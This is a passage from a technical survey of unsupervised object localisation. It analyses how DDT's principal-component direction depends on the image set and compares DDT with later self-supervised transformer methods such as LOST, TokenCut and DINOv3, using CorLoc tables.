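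Even a clear drop in accuracy would not show how the classifier uses the direction, since removing a signal for fur would also hurt the recognition of dogs. Photographs with two objects could help test whether the direction is a general signal for objects. Suppose a VGG network classifies a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle as "dog". If the signal is general, lowering only the dog's scores should shift the prediction towards the bicycle, and lowering the bicycle's scores should raise the probability of "dog". The same direction should have these effects for other pairs of objects.

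## How the choice of images changes the direction

The leading direction depends on both the network and the images in the set. Adding one image changes the mean and the covariance matrix, so it can change the score of every cell in every other image. People who use DDT therefore influence the boxes by choosing the images, even though they don't draw any boxes themselves.

### What a set adds to a single picture

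In the toy image, an object covering 20% of the cells was too small to determine the leading direction. Its contrast with the background had a variance of 4.0, while the contrast between sky and grass had 7.2. Adding a second picture of the same object against a different background, such as sand and water, can make the object determine the leading direction. Suppose sand and water differ along a different channel from sky and grass, and the backgrounds of the two pictures have the same average descriptor. The object's variance across both pictures is still 4.0, because the object appears in each. Each background contrast occurs in only one picture, so its variance is 3.6, and the object determines the leading direction. With ten pictures, each with a different background, the variance of each background contrast would be 0.72.

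The total background variance is the same as before, but it is spread over more directions. Variety therefore helps only if the background contrasts differ from picture to picture. If every picture shows sky above grass, adding more pictures does not change the direction.

Pooling also introduces variation that no single picture contains. If picture $n$ has $K_n$ cells, a mean descriptor $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_n$ and a covariance matrix $C_n$, the covariance of the pool is

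$$C = \sum_n \frac{K_n}{K}\Big[\,C_n + (\bar{\mathbf{x}}_n-\bar{\mathbf{x}})(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_n-\bar{\mathbf{x}})^\top\Big]$$

The second term measures how much the pictures differ from one another on average. Suppose half of the aeroplane photographs were taken at night, and darkness shifts every cell by 5 along one channel. The variance along that channel is 6.25, more than the aeroplane's 4.0, so the leading direction separates day from night. DDT then selects nearly everything in one half of the pictures and nothing in the other.

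Subtracting each picture's own mean before pooling would remove this term. But the scores within each picture would then add up to zero, as they do in SCDA, so DDT could no longer detect that a picture lacks the object.

### Several classes in one set

In the journal version, Wei and colleagues say DDT assumes only that the images contain one common object. In *Image Segmentation-based Unsupervised Multiple Objects Discovery* (2022), Kara, Ammar and colleagues object that co-localisation methods are given perfect groups of images taken from the true labels, and they regard co-localisation as a weakly supervised version of object discovery.

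To measure how much this sorting by class helps, Vo and colleagues ran DDT+ and their own method, rOSD, on the same images under two protocols. The co-localisation protocol takes one class at a time, as before, while the discovery protocol pools the whole collection into one set.

| Collection | DDT+, one class at a time | DDT+, whole collection | rOSD, one class at a time | rOSD, whole collection |
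|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Discovery | 87.9 | 75.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 |
| VOC 6x2 | 67.7 | 54.0 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| VOC 2007 | 48.7 | 43.4 | 46.7 | 49.3 |
| VOC 2012 | 51.1 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 51.2 |
| Six held-out ImageNet categories | 74.8 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 59.4 |

All figures are CorLoc scores with VGG-19 features. VOC 6x2 contains 463 images from six VOC 2007 classes, with left and right views counted as separate classes. Vo and colleagues downloaded the held-out categories again and used up to 200 images of each, so their scores on these categories differ from the ones Wei and colleagues reported.

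Object Discovery gives the clearest comparison because its three classes are almost equal in size and each picture shows one main object. DDT+ loses 13 points there, and about as much with VGG-16. Its score of 75.0 is below the 83.2 that SCDA reached using one picture at a time, so pooling unsuitable pictures can be worse than not pooling.

On the two VOC collections, DDT+ loses only about 5 points, but the protocols differ in more than the choice of image set. The discovery protocol gives large classes more weight and treats the collection as a single class, so a box around any annotated object counts as correct, such as one around the rider in a horse picture. This looser scoring may explain why rOSD's scores rise on VOC, and it suggests that mixing the classes lowers DDT+'s score by more than 5 points.

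The covariance shows where the loss can come from. Suppose half of the pictures show horses and half show aeroplanes. Each object covers a fraction $p$ of its picture, and both contrasts with the background have length $L$ and form an angle $\varphi$. The variance along the average of the two contrasts and along their difference is

$$p(1-p)\,L^2\cos^2(\varphi/2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p\,L^2\sin^2(\varphi/2)$$

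A set with only one class would have variance $p(1-p)L^2$ along its contrast. With $p = 0.2$ and an angle of 60 degrees, mixing the classes lowers this from $0.16L^2$ to $0.12L^2$, which makes it easier for a background contrast to become the leading direction. Above about 84 degrees, the variance along the difference between the classes is larger than the variance along their average. The leading direction then separates horses from aeroplanes, giving one class positive scores, the other negative scores and the background zero.

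When the images contain many classes, the variance specific to each class is spread over many directions, while the variance shared by all the objects still adds up along one. A large mixture of classes should therefore produce a direction that corresponds to objects in general. The smaller losses on VOC, which has 20 classes, are consistent with this, but differences between the protocols could also explain them.

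The held-out categories also give some evidence of whether the direction is general or specific to a category. A single direction for chipmunks, rhinos, stoats, raccoons, rakes and wheelchairs still gives 63.2% correct boxes, so much of DDT+'s accuracy does not require a separate direction for each category. Most of the remaining 11.6 points probably do require one. But four of the six categories are mammals, so a direction for mammals could account for much of the accuracy achieved with the single direction.

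### How rOSD copes with a mixture

rOSD stands for regularised object and structure discovery. It adds up the channels as SCDA does and takes up to 20 local maxima of the aggregation map as likely parts of objects. For each maximum, it compares the descriptor there with every other cell in the picture. It then draws boxes around the region of similar cells at 50 different thresholds.

The next step selects boxes and links pictures to one another. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ has a 1 for each box selected in picture $i$, $e_{ij}$ is 1 when picture $i$ has a link to picture $j$, and $S_{ij}$ contains the similarities between their boxes, rOSD looks for a large value of

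$$\sum_i \sum_j e_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_i^\top S_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j$$

rOSD links each picture to at most ten others and selects at most one box from each local maximum. A horse photograph therefore needs to match only ten others at most, whereas DDT applies one direction to the entire collection. In effect, rOSD partly sorts the pictures by class. On VOC 2007, 59.8% of its links joined pictures of the same class, compared with 50.7% for nearest neighbours based on the network's features.

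The matching takes a lot of computation. On the 3,550 images of VOC 2007, rOSD needed 478 hours of CPU time, which can be split across machines, plus an hour on a GPU. DDT+ needed less than 14 minutes on a GPU. When the images are already sorted by class, DDT+ is also about 2 points more accurate than rOSD on both VOC collections.

The performance of DDT+ drops more when the task is to find several objects per picture. Vo and colleagues adapted it to this task by drawing boxes around the five largest positive regions. On VOC 2007, it found 43.3% of the true boxes when run on one class at a time and 28.1% when run on the whole collection, compared with 49.4% and 37.6% for rOSD.

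### A second object in most of the pictures

Pictures of the same class may also have other things in common. Suppose every picture in a horse set also shows a rider, the horse covers 20% of the cells and the rider 10%, and both differ equally strongly from a uniform background. The scores then depend on how similar the features of horse and rider are. The table gives the scores as multiples of the length of the contrast with the background, with the sign chosen so that the horse's score is positive.

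| Angle between the two contrasts | Horse | Rider | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees (unrelated features) | +0.80 | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| 60 degrees (partly shared features) | +0.71 | +0.41 | −0.26 |

If the horse and rider have unrelated features, the rider scores even lower than the background, because a cell showing the horse cannot also show the rider, so their features have negative covariance. The same effect may help DDT ignore people beside wheelchairs. If the horse and rider share some features, both score above zero, and DDT draws one box around them when they touch.

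A companion can also displace the intended object. If the object covers 10% of the cells in every image and the companion covers 20% of the cells in four images out of five, their shares of the pool are 10% and 16%. With equally strong contrasts, the companion contributes about one and a half times as much variance, so DDT boxes it even though it is missing from a fifth of the images. Kara and colleagues raise the related concern that methods comparing images to find several objects may favour the most frequent ones.

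Adding pictures of horses without riders would help, unlike adding more pictures of horses with riders, because it would reduce the rider's share of the pool without reducing the horse's.

### How many pictures DDT needs

In *Large-Scale Unsupervised Object Discovery*, Vo, Sizikova and colleagues (2021) tested DDT on much larger mixed collections. They compared it with their own method, LOD, and with EdgeBoxes, a proposal generator that examines the edges in one picture at a time.

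| Collection | Pictures | EdgeBoxes | DDT | LOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, sample | 20,000 | 28.8 | 38.2 | 48.5 |
| COCO | 120,000 | 29.1 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| OpenImages, sample | 50,000 | 32.7 | 34.8 | 48.1 |
| OpenImages | 1.7 million | 32.8 | 34.8 | 47.7 |

(These are probably scores for DDT+, because Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, list the same 38.2 under that name.)

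Using 34 times as many OpenImages pictures made no difference to DDT's results. The mean and covariance are averages, and a sample of 50,000 pictures is already enough to estimate them closely, so adding more pictures of the same kind hardly changes the direction. On OpenImages, DDT is only 2 points better than EdgeBoxes, which uses no learned features and does not compare pictures. A single direction seems to give little benefit in such a varied collection.

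LOD also uses a leading eigenvector, but computes it from a matrix of similarities between candidate boxes. Because the similarities are never negative, the eigenvector can be chosen with no negative entries, and a larger entry always means a better-supported box. LOD therefore avoids DDT's sign ambiguity. It then combines these entries with PageRank, a method for ranking linked web pages.

Neither Wei and colleagues nor Vo and colleagues varied the number of pictures within a class, so the best evidence about small sets comes from the PSOL experiments, where DDT reached 84.55% on CUB-200 with about 30 training pictures per bird species. Birds in those pictures are fairly easy to locate, so 30 may not be enough for harder objects such as chairs.

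The number of different backgrounds probably matters more than the number of cells, because the hundreds of descriptors from one photograph all come from the same scene. In the toy example, where a single background contrast has variance 7.2, an object with variance 4.0 needs two different backgrounds, and a fainter object with variance 1.0 needs eight. Five aeroplane photographs from one airport would share tarmac and buildings as well as aeroplanes. One could test this directly by drawing random subsets of 2, 5, 10 and 50 pictures from each class, computing a direction from each, and scoring the boxes on the remaining pictures.

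### Pictures without the object

A web search for aeroplanes will also return some pictures without one. These noisy pictures add background to the pool, which weakens the object's contrast, but the effect is small when the noise is moderate. If aeroplanes cover 30% of the cells in the pictures that contain them, and 18% of all the pictures lack one, the aeroplane's share of the pool, $p$, falls from 0.30 to about 0.25. The factor $p(1-p)$ then falls by only 12%.

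Wei and colleagues treat an image with no positive cells as certainly noisy, and consider any other image more likely to be noisy the fewer positive cells it has.

They tested how well DDT detects noisy pictures on Object Discovery, which has 18 in its airplane class, 11 in its car class and 7 in its horse class. For comparison, they reran the published program of Tang and colleagues, the only earlier co-localisation method they knew of that could handle noise. They plotted a ROC curve for each class, which shows the share of noisy pictures a method catches against the share of good ones it wrongly rejects. They concluded from the curves that DDT is significantly better.

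The areas under the curves are not reported, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The samples are also small. With seven noisy horse pictures, identifying one more raises the detection rate by 14 percentage points.

The number of positive cells depends on the object's size as well as its presence. A distant aeroplane and a stray patch of background can both produce three positive cells, so the count cannot distinguish them. The method also relies on the eigenvector having the right sign. With the wrong sign, pictures of background alone would have the most positive cells, so the filter would keep them and reject close-ups of the object.

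DDT can detect that one picture lacks the common object, but not that the whole set has no common object. The scores average zero over the set, so some cells must have positive scores unless every score is zero. A hundred unrelated photographs will therefore still produce a direction and some boxes. If the leading eigenvalue accounts for only a small share of the total variance, that might indicate that the pictures have little in common. But a recurring contrast between sky and ground could make that share large even without a common object.

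### Filtering pictures from the web

Wei and colleagues used the noise filter to clean training data for classifiers. They took two collections of web pictures that Zhuang and colleagues assembled in 2017: WebCars, with 213,072 pictures of 431 car models, and WebImageNet, with 61,639 pictures in 100 categories. They ran DDT on each category and calculated the percentage of positive cells in each picture. One version of the filter removed only pictures with no positive cells, and the other removed every picture in which at most 10% of the cells were positive.

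They then trained a plain classifier and one with an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to informative regions of a picture.

| Training data and method | WebCars | WebImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, no filter | 66.86 | 58.81 |
| Plain classifier, filter at 0% | 69.79 | 62.31 |
| Plain classifier, filter at 10% | 71.66 | 65.59 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 76.58 | 71.24 |
| Attention classifier, filter at 0% | 76.18 | 69.50 |
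| Attention classifier, filter at 10% | 78.92 | 73.06 |

With the plain classifier, the 10% filter improved accuracy by 4.8 points on WebCars and 6.8 on WebImageNet. This is good evidence that the filter removes pictures that harm training, because each comparison uses the same kind of classifier with and without it. Wei and colleagues say the higher threshold works better because noisy pictures often contain small regions related to the category.

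The gains with the attention classifier are harder to attribute. The method of Zhuang and colleagues has its own noise filter, and on WebImageNet it also uses 5,000 negative pictures. DDT's filter is about 2 points better than that method at the 10% threshold and slightly worse at 0%. The table doesn't show how much DDT's filter adds, because it includes no attention classifier trained without a filter.

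The 10% threshold also removes pictures in which the object is present but small. On WebCars, the filter probably misses pictures of the wrong car model, because the direction for a folder of one model is likely to mark cars in general.

### Training a detector on web pictures

Wei and colleagues also collected 12,776 pictures by searching Google's image search for the names of the 20 VOC classes. The 10% filter left 10,081 of them, and DDT drew one box in each. They called the result WebVOC and added it to the VOC pictures used to train the detector Faster R-CNN. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most objects in every class with few false detections.

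| Training data | VOC 2007 test | VOC 2012 test |
|---|---|---|
| VOC pictures with hand-drawn boxes | 73.2 | 70.4 |
| The same, plus WebVOC with DDT boxes | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| The same VOC pictures, plus COCO with hand-drawn boxes | 78.8 | 75.9 |

WebVOC gave half as much improvement as COCO on VOC 2007 and almost three quarters as much on VOC 2012. This is a large gain for 10,000 unannotated pictures, since COCO has about 120,000 pictures with hand-drawn boxes.

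The gains by class do not correspond to DDT's accuracy on VOC. The largest gain on the 2007 test was for bottles, from 52.1 to 61.2, although bottles are among DDT's worst classes. Potted plants, another weak class for DDT, rose from 38.8 to 46.3. An image search for "bottle" may return mostly pictures of a single large bottle, which would be much easier for DDT to locate than the bottles on a crowded table in VOC. Alternatively, the detector may benefit from the additional pictures even when the boxes are poor.

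The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the table has no run where the detector trains on the same web pictures with boxes from another source. A run with a box around each whole picture would show how much of the gain comes from the pictures alone, and a run with SCDA's boxes would show whether comparing pictures across the set helped. Wei and colleagues also show only sample boxes from WebVOC. Hand-drawn boxes for a few hundred of its pictures would be enough to measure DDT's accuracy on them.

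## The same step on self-supervised transformers

Since 2021, much of the work on finding objects without box labels has used vision transformers in place of VGG. These transformers can be trained without category labels, and most of the methods process one image at a time, so nobody has to group the images by object first. Several methods still separate the object from the background by projecting features onto one direction or taking the sign of an eigenvector. They differ in how they compute that direction or eigenvector and in how they decide which side is the object.

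### Patch features learned without labels

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. With patches of that size, a 480 by 480 pixel picture gives a grid of 30 by 30 patches, whose vectors correspond to DDT's descriptors. The network adds one more vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and ends up summarising the whole picture.

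To update the vectors, each layer multiplies each one by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these in their rows and $d$ is the length of the vectors, the layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. A patch therefore receives most from the patches whose keys match its query. Most object-finding methods take the keys of the last layer as their patch features. The choice matters a great deal. With their method LOST, Siméoni and colleagues reached a CorLoc of 61.9 on VOC 2007 with keys, 50.5 with values and 30.8 with queries.

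DINO trains two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, on different views of the same photograph. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta_s$ so that its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's parameters $\theta_t$ follow as a slow running average,

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_s$$

with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training. The network never receives a category name.

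DINO is trained without ImageNet's labels but still depends on its photographs, which people collected to illustrate categories and which mostly show one clear subject. *VINO* (2026) reports that a DINO model trained on video of a walk through Venice scores only 24.8 on VOC 2012. A model of the same size trained on ImageNet scored 46.2 when Siméoni and colleagues drew boxes from its class token's attention. The two tests may differ in more than the training pictures, but the gap suggests that the selection of photographs helps the model locate objects, as labels did before.

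### Starting from the patch with the fewest matches

LOST assumes that patches on one object have positive dot products with each other and negative ones with background patches, and that the object covers less area than the background. A patch with few positive dot products is therefore likely to lie on the object.

For each patch, LOST counts the patches whose dot product with it is zero or more. The patch with the lowest count becomes the seed. LOST then looks at the 100 patches with the lowest counts and keeps those that match the seed, which gives a set $S$. A patch $q$ with features $\mathbf{f}_q$ belongs to the object if

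$$\mathbf{f}_q^\top \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{f}_s \ge 0$$

and the box surrounds the connected region that contains the seed. With the seed alone, CorLoc on VOC 2007 falls from 61.9 to 38.3, because the box often covers only the most distinctive part of the object.

The final test projects each patch vector onto one direction and thresholds the result at zero, as in DDT. But the direction is the sum of a few selected patch vectors, so it doesn't have to be the direction of largest variation, and the seed determines its sign.

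In the toy image, for example, if we subtract the mean from the 20 descriptors and then apply LOST's rule, sky, grass and object cells each match only cells of their own kind.

| Object's share of the cells | Matches per sky cell | Matches per grass cell | Matches per object cell | Where LOST puts the seed | What DDT's direction separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8 | 8 | 4 | object | sky from grass |
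| 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 10 | sky or grass | object from background |

When the object covers 20% of the cells, LOST marks exactly the object, while DDT separates the two backgrounds. When it covers half, DDT finds the object and LOST marks a strip of sky or grass. In this example, LOST works only if the object covers less than a third of the cells, and DDT only if it covers more than 36%. Siméoni and colleagues acknowledge that LOST can start in the background when an object covers most of the picture.

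### Taking the smaller side of a graph eigenvector

Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Spectral Methods*, treat a picture as a graph whose nodes are patches. The weight $w_{uv}$ between two patches is the dot product of their keys, or zero if that is negative, plus a term for similar colours. They then look for one number $y_u$ per patch that changes as little as possible between similar patches, which means a small value of

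$$\sum_{u,v} w_{uv}\,(y_u - y_v)^2$$

The method gives each patch a number, keeping the differences between similar patches small. Giving every patch the same number makes these differences zero but separates nothing, so the method uses the next-best solution, an eigenvector of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian. The normalisation discourages splitting off tiny groups. The method then divides the picture into patches with positive values and patches with negative values, and draws a box around the smaller side.

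This eigenvector has one entry per patch, so the graph method has to compute a new one for each image. DDT's eigenvector has one entry per channel, so DDT can reuse it on new images.

DDT has no rule for choosing the sign, and one wrong choice spoils every box in the set. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues choose it separately for each picture by taking the smaller side as the object. A mistake then affects only one picture, but the rule has to hold for each one. If an aeroplane fills 60% of a photograph, the rule would select the background, while DDT with the right sign can still mark the aeroplane.

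As with a wrong sign in DDT, many of these mistakes don't lower CorLoc, because a box around nearly the whole picture still counts as correct for a large object. The smaller-side rule therefore lowers the published scores less than it would if they measured how accurately the method outlines objects.

Some failures come from the first eigenvector itself. When a VOC picture has a border or frame, this eigenvector nearly always separates the frame from the rest. It also tends to select a group of people as one region. Both splits follow a strong contrast in the picture, but not the one a user wants.

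TokenCut, a related method, simplifies the graph by giving a weight of 1 to pairs of patches whose keys have a cosine similarity above a threshold, and a weight of almost zero to all other pairs. It then divides the graph in a similar way.

### The first principal component again

The method of Lv and colleagues is the closest to DDT, which they cite as a similar idea. They compute the same score, $\boldsymbol{\xi}_1^\top(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})$, but from the patches of a single image. Without the benefit of pooling across images, the method depends more on their further training to make backgrounds alike.

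They also threshold the map at 0.5, which they call its median value, whereas DDT uses zero. A true median would select half of every picture, so they probably mean the midpoint of a map scaled from 0 to 1. For a small object, this threshold is closer than zero to the halfway point between the object and background values, so it should include less background. They give no rule for choosing the sign.

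How well the first component works depends on the features. On DINO's features without further training, TokenCut's graph method outperformed it on all four collections of outlined objects, by 6.5 to 11.9 points of IoU. After further training, the first component outperformed graph partitioning on all three collections tested, including ECSSD, where it scored 72.7 against 66.0. A proposed explanation is that the graph method then picks out mainly the most distinctive part of an object, while the principal component covers more of it.

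For video, Lv and colleagues pool the patches of 20 frames, much as DDT pools features across a set of images. They compute one covariance matrix from the patch features and another from features of the optical flow, which records how each point moves between frames. They then take the leading eigenvector of a weighted sum of the two matrices, with three times as much weight on motion. On the DAVIS videos the average IoU was 69.0, compared with 64.3 for TokenCut, but on SegTrackv2 it was 57.6, compared with TokenCut's 59.6.

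DINOv2, the successor to DINO, illustrates its features with the first principal component of the patches from several related images. The paper keeps the patches with positive values and discards the rest as background. A second principal component analysis on the remaining patches supplies the colours, so matching parts, such as the wings of different birds, have the same colour. This applies DDT's pooling and positive-side rule to new features, and the analysis still doesn't determine the component's sign. The images show that the step can work, but they don't measure how often it does.

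### DDT+ compared with the later methods

Siméoni and colleagues compared LOST with DDT+ on the VOC training and validation images and on 19,817 COCO images. Later papers repeated the comparison with their own methods.

| Method | Features | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT+ | VGG-19, trained with labels | 50.2 | 53.1 | 38.2 |
| LOD | VGG-16, trained with labels | 53.6 | 55.1 | 48.5 |
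| LOST | DINO | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| Deep Spectral Methods | DINO | 62.7 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| TokenCut | DINO | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |
| First component of one picture | DINO with further training | 70.6 | 72.1 | 63.5 |

The DDT+ scores for VOC are higher than the 48.5 and 51.1 that Wei and colleagues reported with the same algorithm. They left out images with only difficult or truncated objects, computed a direction for each class and averaged over classes. Siméoni and colleagues included all the images and counted a box around any annotated object as correct.

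They also give DDT+ scores of 43.4 and 46.3 for the smaller picture sets. These match the scores that Vo and colleagues obtained by running DDT+ on each whole collection at once, so the DDT+ scores in the table probably come from mixed collections too. Mixing the classes lowers the scores, but adding the remaining pictures and objects raises them by 6.8 points on each collection, perhaps because many truncated objects are close to the camera and fill much of the frame.

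LOST leads DDT+ by about 11 points on both versions of both VOC collections, so the choice of pictures hardly affects the comparison. The lead does depend on the protocol. DDT+ was designed for pictures of one class, and when Vo and colleagues ran it on one class at a time on the smaller sets, it scored 48.7 and 51.1. This reduces LOST's lead to about 6 points, and LOST was scored more leniently.

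The method in the last row, from Lv and colleagues, draws a box around each separate region as well as one around all of them together, unless a region nearly fills the combined box. CorLoc does not penalise the extra boxes, so this method has the advantage of several attempts at many pictures where the others get one.

### New features or better rules

The methods in the table changed the features and the rule together. Siméoni and colleagues separated the two by running LOST on other networks.

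| Network | Trained with | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | labels | 42.0 | 47.2 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 33.5 | 39.1 | 25.5 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 36.8 | 42.7 | 26.5 |
| Small transformer | DINO | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |

LOST's rule suits the features of DINO's transformer, but it is not better in general. With VGG-16, LOST scores 6 to 8 points lower than DDT+ does with VGG-19.

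VGG's activations are never negative after the ReLU step. Using them directly would make every dot product zero or more, so every patch would match every other and LOST would box the whole picture. Siméoni and colleagues must have used the values from before that step or changed them in some way, but they don't explain which. The VGG result therefore needs some caution, because a different adjustment might give a different score.

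By contrast, LOD, which Vo and colleagues designed for convolutional features, scored lower on VOC 2007 with DINO's features (43.2) than with VGG-16's (53.6). Siméoni and colleagues also had to replace its candidate boxes, though, because the original ones worked badly with transformers.

The two ResNet-50 rows are for the same architecture trained with and without labels. The version trained without labels is 1 to 4 points better, so at least for LOST, separating the object does not require training with labels. This may not hold for DDT, since neither row uses a principal component.

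For transformers, the training method matters much more. LOST scored only 16.9 with DeiT, a transformer trained with ImageNet labels. Siméoni and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gap between DeiT and DINO comes from the labels or from DINO's stronger alterations of the training images. Training without labels does not guarantee a high score. With the small transformer, the graph method of Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues scored 61.6 on VOC 2007 after DINO training but only 37.3 after training with MoCo-v3, another self-supervised method. With a larger transformer, it scored 61.6 with DINO and 61.1 with MoCo-v3.

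Features with low scores can still contain information about objects. *Spec$^2$R* (2026) describes a way to repair the patch features of transformers trained with labels, and tests it with TokenCut. The repair raised CorLoc on VOC 2007 by 29.85 points for one model and 14.45 for another. None of the repaired models surpassed DINO. The closest, DeiT-Distilled, gained only 1.82 points, so a transformer trained with labels can do fairly well without repair.

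None of these papers makes the comparison most relevant to DDT, which would compute one leading direction per class from DINO's features. Using the same image sets as Wei and colleagues and changing only the network would show how much of the difference between DDT+ and the newer methods comes from the features alone.

### Depth maps and newer networks

*DADO* (Gonzalez, Talavera and Radeva, October 2025) reports a CorLoc of 78.3 on VOC 2007 and 74.2 on VOC 2012. It lists MOST, a 2023 method, at 74.8 and 77.4, so DADO is ahead on VOC 2007 but behind on VOC 2012.

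DADO combines DINO's attention map, which shows how strongly the class token draws on each patch, with a depth map from a second network, instead of using a principal component. It divides the depth map into overlapping layers, discards the farthest ones as background and looks for regions with high attention in each remaining layer. On VOC 2007, attention alone scored 61.62, and adding depth raised this to 69.64. Dividing the depth map into separate layers gave 72.70, and letting neighbouring layers overlap by 30% gave 78.30, because objects that extend far in depth were no longer split in two. Most of DADO's lead over LOST therefore comes from depth. Like Lv and colleagues' method, DADO can also return several boxes per image.

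Gonzalez and colleagues chose DINO over DINOv2, which scored only 53.74 with attention alone. This is surprising because DINOv2 is stronger on most tasks. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper that introduced the next model in the series, also reports that DINOv2 fails at object discovery despite doing well on tasks that require a prediction for every pixel.

According to that paper, DINOv3 solves the problem. With TokenCut, its largest, 7-billion-parameter model scores 66.1 on VOC 2007, 69.5 on VOC 2012 and 55.1 on COCO 20k. The VOC 2007 score is 5.9 points better than that of the earlier DINO models. But the comparison uses the network's final output vectors, while TokenCut works best on DINO with keys. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) used keys and obtained 68.7 with a DINO model far smaller than DINOv3's largest. The three DINOv3 models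 they tested, all smaller than the 7-billion version, scored between 39.6 and 42.5 with keys and between 40.7 and 48.6 with output vectors.

### Patches with very long vectors

One cause of DINOv2's failure is a small number of patches with unusually long vectors. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found these patches mainly in plain parts of the background, such as empty sky, and concluded that the network reuses them for internal computations because they contain little information about the picture. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds that the long vectors hold information about the picture as a whole.

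A few such patches can determine the first principal component. Suppose an object covers 20% of the patches and differs from the background by a vector of length $L$. This difference contributes a variance of $0.16L^2$. If 2% of the patches are outliers that differ from the rest by a vector of length $R$ in an unrelated direction, they contribute about $0.02R^2$, which is larger once $R$ exceeds about $2.9L$. The first component then separates a few patches of empty sky from everything else, including the object.

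The smaller-side rule makes this worse because the outliers are the smaller side, so the box would surround some plain background. This would happen even though the direction explains more variance than any other and the network evidently uses the vectors. A large variance, or an important role in the network's computation, is therefore no evidence that a direction represents an object.

Darcet and colleagues give the network a few extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no patch. Training with registers removes the long patch vectors and makes object discovery possible with larger models. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* moves the outliers into an extra vector without retraining, and reports a gain of about 20 points of CorLoc over models without registers.

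Gonzalez and colleagues blame registers for DINOv2's poor attention maps. This mistakes the remedy for the cause, because the original DINOv2 has no registers, and Darcet and colleagues introduced them to remove the artefacts.

Registers also only partly solve the problem. When Lin and colleagues ran TokenCut on the keys of DINOv2 models trained with registers, CorLoc on VOC 2007 rose from 46.4 to 58.9 for the large model but only from 47.7 to 49.0 for the base model. Adding a register to the large model without retraining raised CorLoc by only 2.8 points, compared with the 20 points reported for this method in another set-up. DINOv3 has built-in registers and still does badly in their tests.

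### Directions that appear on white noise

Lin and colleagues found a more widespread problem by giving the networks pictures of random pixels. White noise contains no object and no large-scale pattern. Yet the leading principal components of the keys form smooth patterns across the grid, such as waves or gradients. These patterns must come from the network. (They call this pareidolia, after people's tendency to see faces in random shapes.)

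In the base model of DINOv2, 62 of the 768 directions are leading components in which neighbouring patches have similar values, and together they hold 53% of the variance in real photographs. In the base model of DINOv3, 13 such components hold 65%. In DINO, the share is small.

Their correction shrinks each of these directions $j$ by the factor

$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{\frac{\text{median}_{k>s}\,\lambda_k}{\lambda_j}}$$

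where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$ on the noise picture, and the median runs over the directions after the first $s$, which are the ones they kept. One noise picture is enough to correct a model for all later photographs.

| Model, with TokenCut on keys | VOC 2007 | VOC 2007, corrected | COCO 20k | COCO 20k, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, base | 68.7 | not tested | 59.0 | not tested |
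| DINOv2, base | 47.7 | 65.4 | 40.4 | 55.6 |
| DINOv3, base | 42.5 | 68.1 | 27.0 | 58.7 |

The correction brings both newer models close to DINO, so their features already contained the information needed to find objects. Shrinking the same number of random directions did not have this effect. On the CUB-200 test images, both corrected models scored 95.0 without using the bird's species, about 10 points more than DDT with VGG-16.

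*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) instead selects the parts of the attention layers that respond most to objects. It reports gains over TokenCut of 7.8 to 12.4 points for DINOv2 and 3.6 to 5.7 for DINOv3. In Lin and colleagues' tests on VOC 2007, the same method changed the score by −5.0 to +6.0 points, so its benefit seems to depend on the model and set-up.

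Lin and colleagues also added DINOv3's noise pattern to DINO's keys. When the pattern accounted for about the same share of the variance as in DINOv3, DINO's accuracy fell to DINOv3's level. Scattering the pattern's values randomly over the patches lowered accuracy as much, so the drop came from the amount of variance, not the pattern's shape.

Part of the pattern probably encodes position. Removing only the directions that predict where a patch lies in the picture raised the base DINOv3 model's score from 42.5 to 56.0 on VOC 2007. The gain for DINOv2 was much smaller, from 47.7 to 49.6.

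The likely cause is a training task, used for DINOv2 and DINOv3 but not DINO, in which the network must predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Lin and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers that differed only in this task. The networks trained with it were worse at object discovery, and their noise patterns stayed strong in the last layer instead of fading as they did in the other networks. Lin and colleagues argue that the task trains a network to fill in features where the picture provides no evidence.

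These tests used TokenCut, so they don't directly show what DDT's first principal component would highlight. Pooling images helps DDT cope with varied backgrounds, but it would not help with a pattern that the network adds to every image, because that pattern accounts for the same share of the variance however many images are pooled.

Removing the leading components of real photographs does not work reliably either. When Lin and colleagues removed as many components as their correction shrinks, the score on VOC 2007 rose from 42.5 to 59.1 for the base DINOv3 model but fell from 47.7 to 30.1 for the base DINOv2 model. In DINOv2, some of the directions with the most variance are evidently needed to find the object.
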